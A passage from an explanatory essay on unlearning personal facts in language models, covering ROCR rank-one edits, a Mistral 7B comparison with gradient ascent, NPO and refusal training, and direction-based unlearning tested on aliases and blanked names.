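A little algebra shows what this does to any other pattern x. The output moves by s(x)R, where

s(x) = k_fᵀPx / (1 + k_fᵀPk_f)

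If k_fᵀPk_f is 9, the pattern King's name produces moves 90% of the way to Trump, a pattern with half as much overlap moves 45% of the way, and a protected Wikipedia pattern doesn't move. A description of King is therefore redirected only to the extent that its pattern in that layer resembles the name's pattern.

The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell in Mistral 7B, the second model in the study, for people the model was supposed to forget and for those it was supposed to remember.

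| Method | Forget: plain question | Forget: multiple choice | Forget: letter by letter | Remember: plain question | Remember: letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 43% | 3% | 55% | 16% | 42% |
| NPO | 53% | 4% | 80% | 27% | 72% |
| Training to refuse | 33% | 11% | Rose 3% | 13% | Rose 7% |
| ROCR | 59% | 19% | 22% | 7% | Rose 3% |

NPO did better than ROCR when the model had to answer one letter at a time, but it damaged the model's answers about other people almost as much as its answers about the people it was meant to forget. ROCR was far more selective. On both models and with every form of question, it reduced the probability of a correct answer about a remembered person by no more than 8%. A ROCR edit took 21 seconds, while the slowest of the ordinary methods took up to 40 minutes.

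Redirection also makes the model generate fluent but false statements. When asked for King's first novel, the edited model gave *The Art of the Deal*. If a company used this method for someone like Brian Hood, who had complained about false statements, it would replace the old falsehoods with new ones. Ye and colleagues also tried redirecting the name to random noise or to a refusal. Both worked, though less consistently, and either would be better for a real person.

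Because ORT always names the person, these results don't cover questions about "the author of *Carrie*". The edit may not always work on such questions. The phrase ends with the title of a novel, so the early layer may produce the novel's pattern there, and the model may not represent King until a later layer, after the edit has been applied. The method worked best in fairly early layers, but the tests that showed this also used his name. The study also didn't test aliases, such as the pen name Richard Bachman.

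### Whether an internal target depends on the name used to find it

One objection to all these methods is that developers use names to find the internal target. ROCR starts with five sentences containing "Stephen King", and Anthropic trains its probes on examples that a model wrote from rules about listed chemicals. If the name determines what the method finds, a prohibition moved inside the model still depends on a word list, which is now just harder to see.

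Kripke used the metre stick to argue that a description can fix what a word refers to without becoming the word's meaning. Similarly, a name can help a researcher find a representation that the model also uses when the name is absent. Whether she has found one depends on how the model works, so she has to test it on inputs without the name.

Mahmood and colleagues ran such a test. They averaged the model's internal activity on prompts that named a person, then subtracted the average for prompts about other people and things to get a direction associated with that person. When the model's state pointed strongly in this direction, their method shrank only that part of the state. They then trained the model to behave this way permanently.

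The effect did extend beyond the name. Besides the drop for descriptions reported earlier, the share of alias prompts that recovered information about the person from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 89% before unlearning to 22% after it. For prompts with the name blanked out, the share fell less, from 40% to 22%. This is the best available evidence for the reply, but the method also used the person's name on the output side, by penalising the model during training for writing it. Without that penalty, the model gave more probability to words associated with the person than it had before unlearning.

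The results also varied between models. A smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters stopped writing the forgotten names entirely but tripled the probability it gave to associated words at the start of its answers. A developer who searched its output for names would have judged the removal a success.

An internal direction can also be too broad. A direction that separates Taylor Swift from politicians and scientists may mostly represent being a pop star, so singling her out requires comparing her with other pop stars too. Mahmood and colleagues used prompts about other people for this reason, but at least one other musician was still affected.
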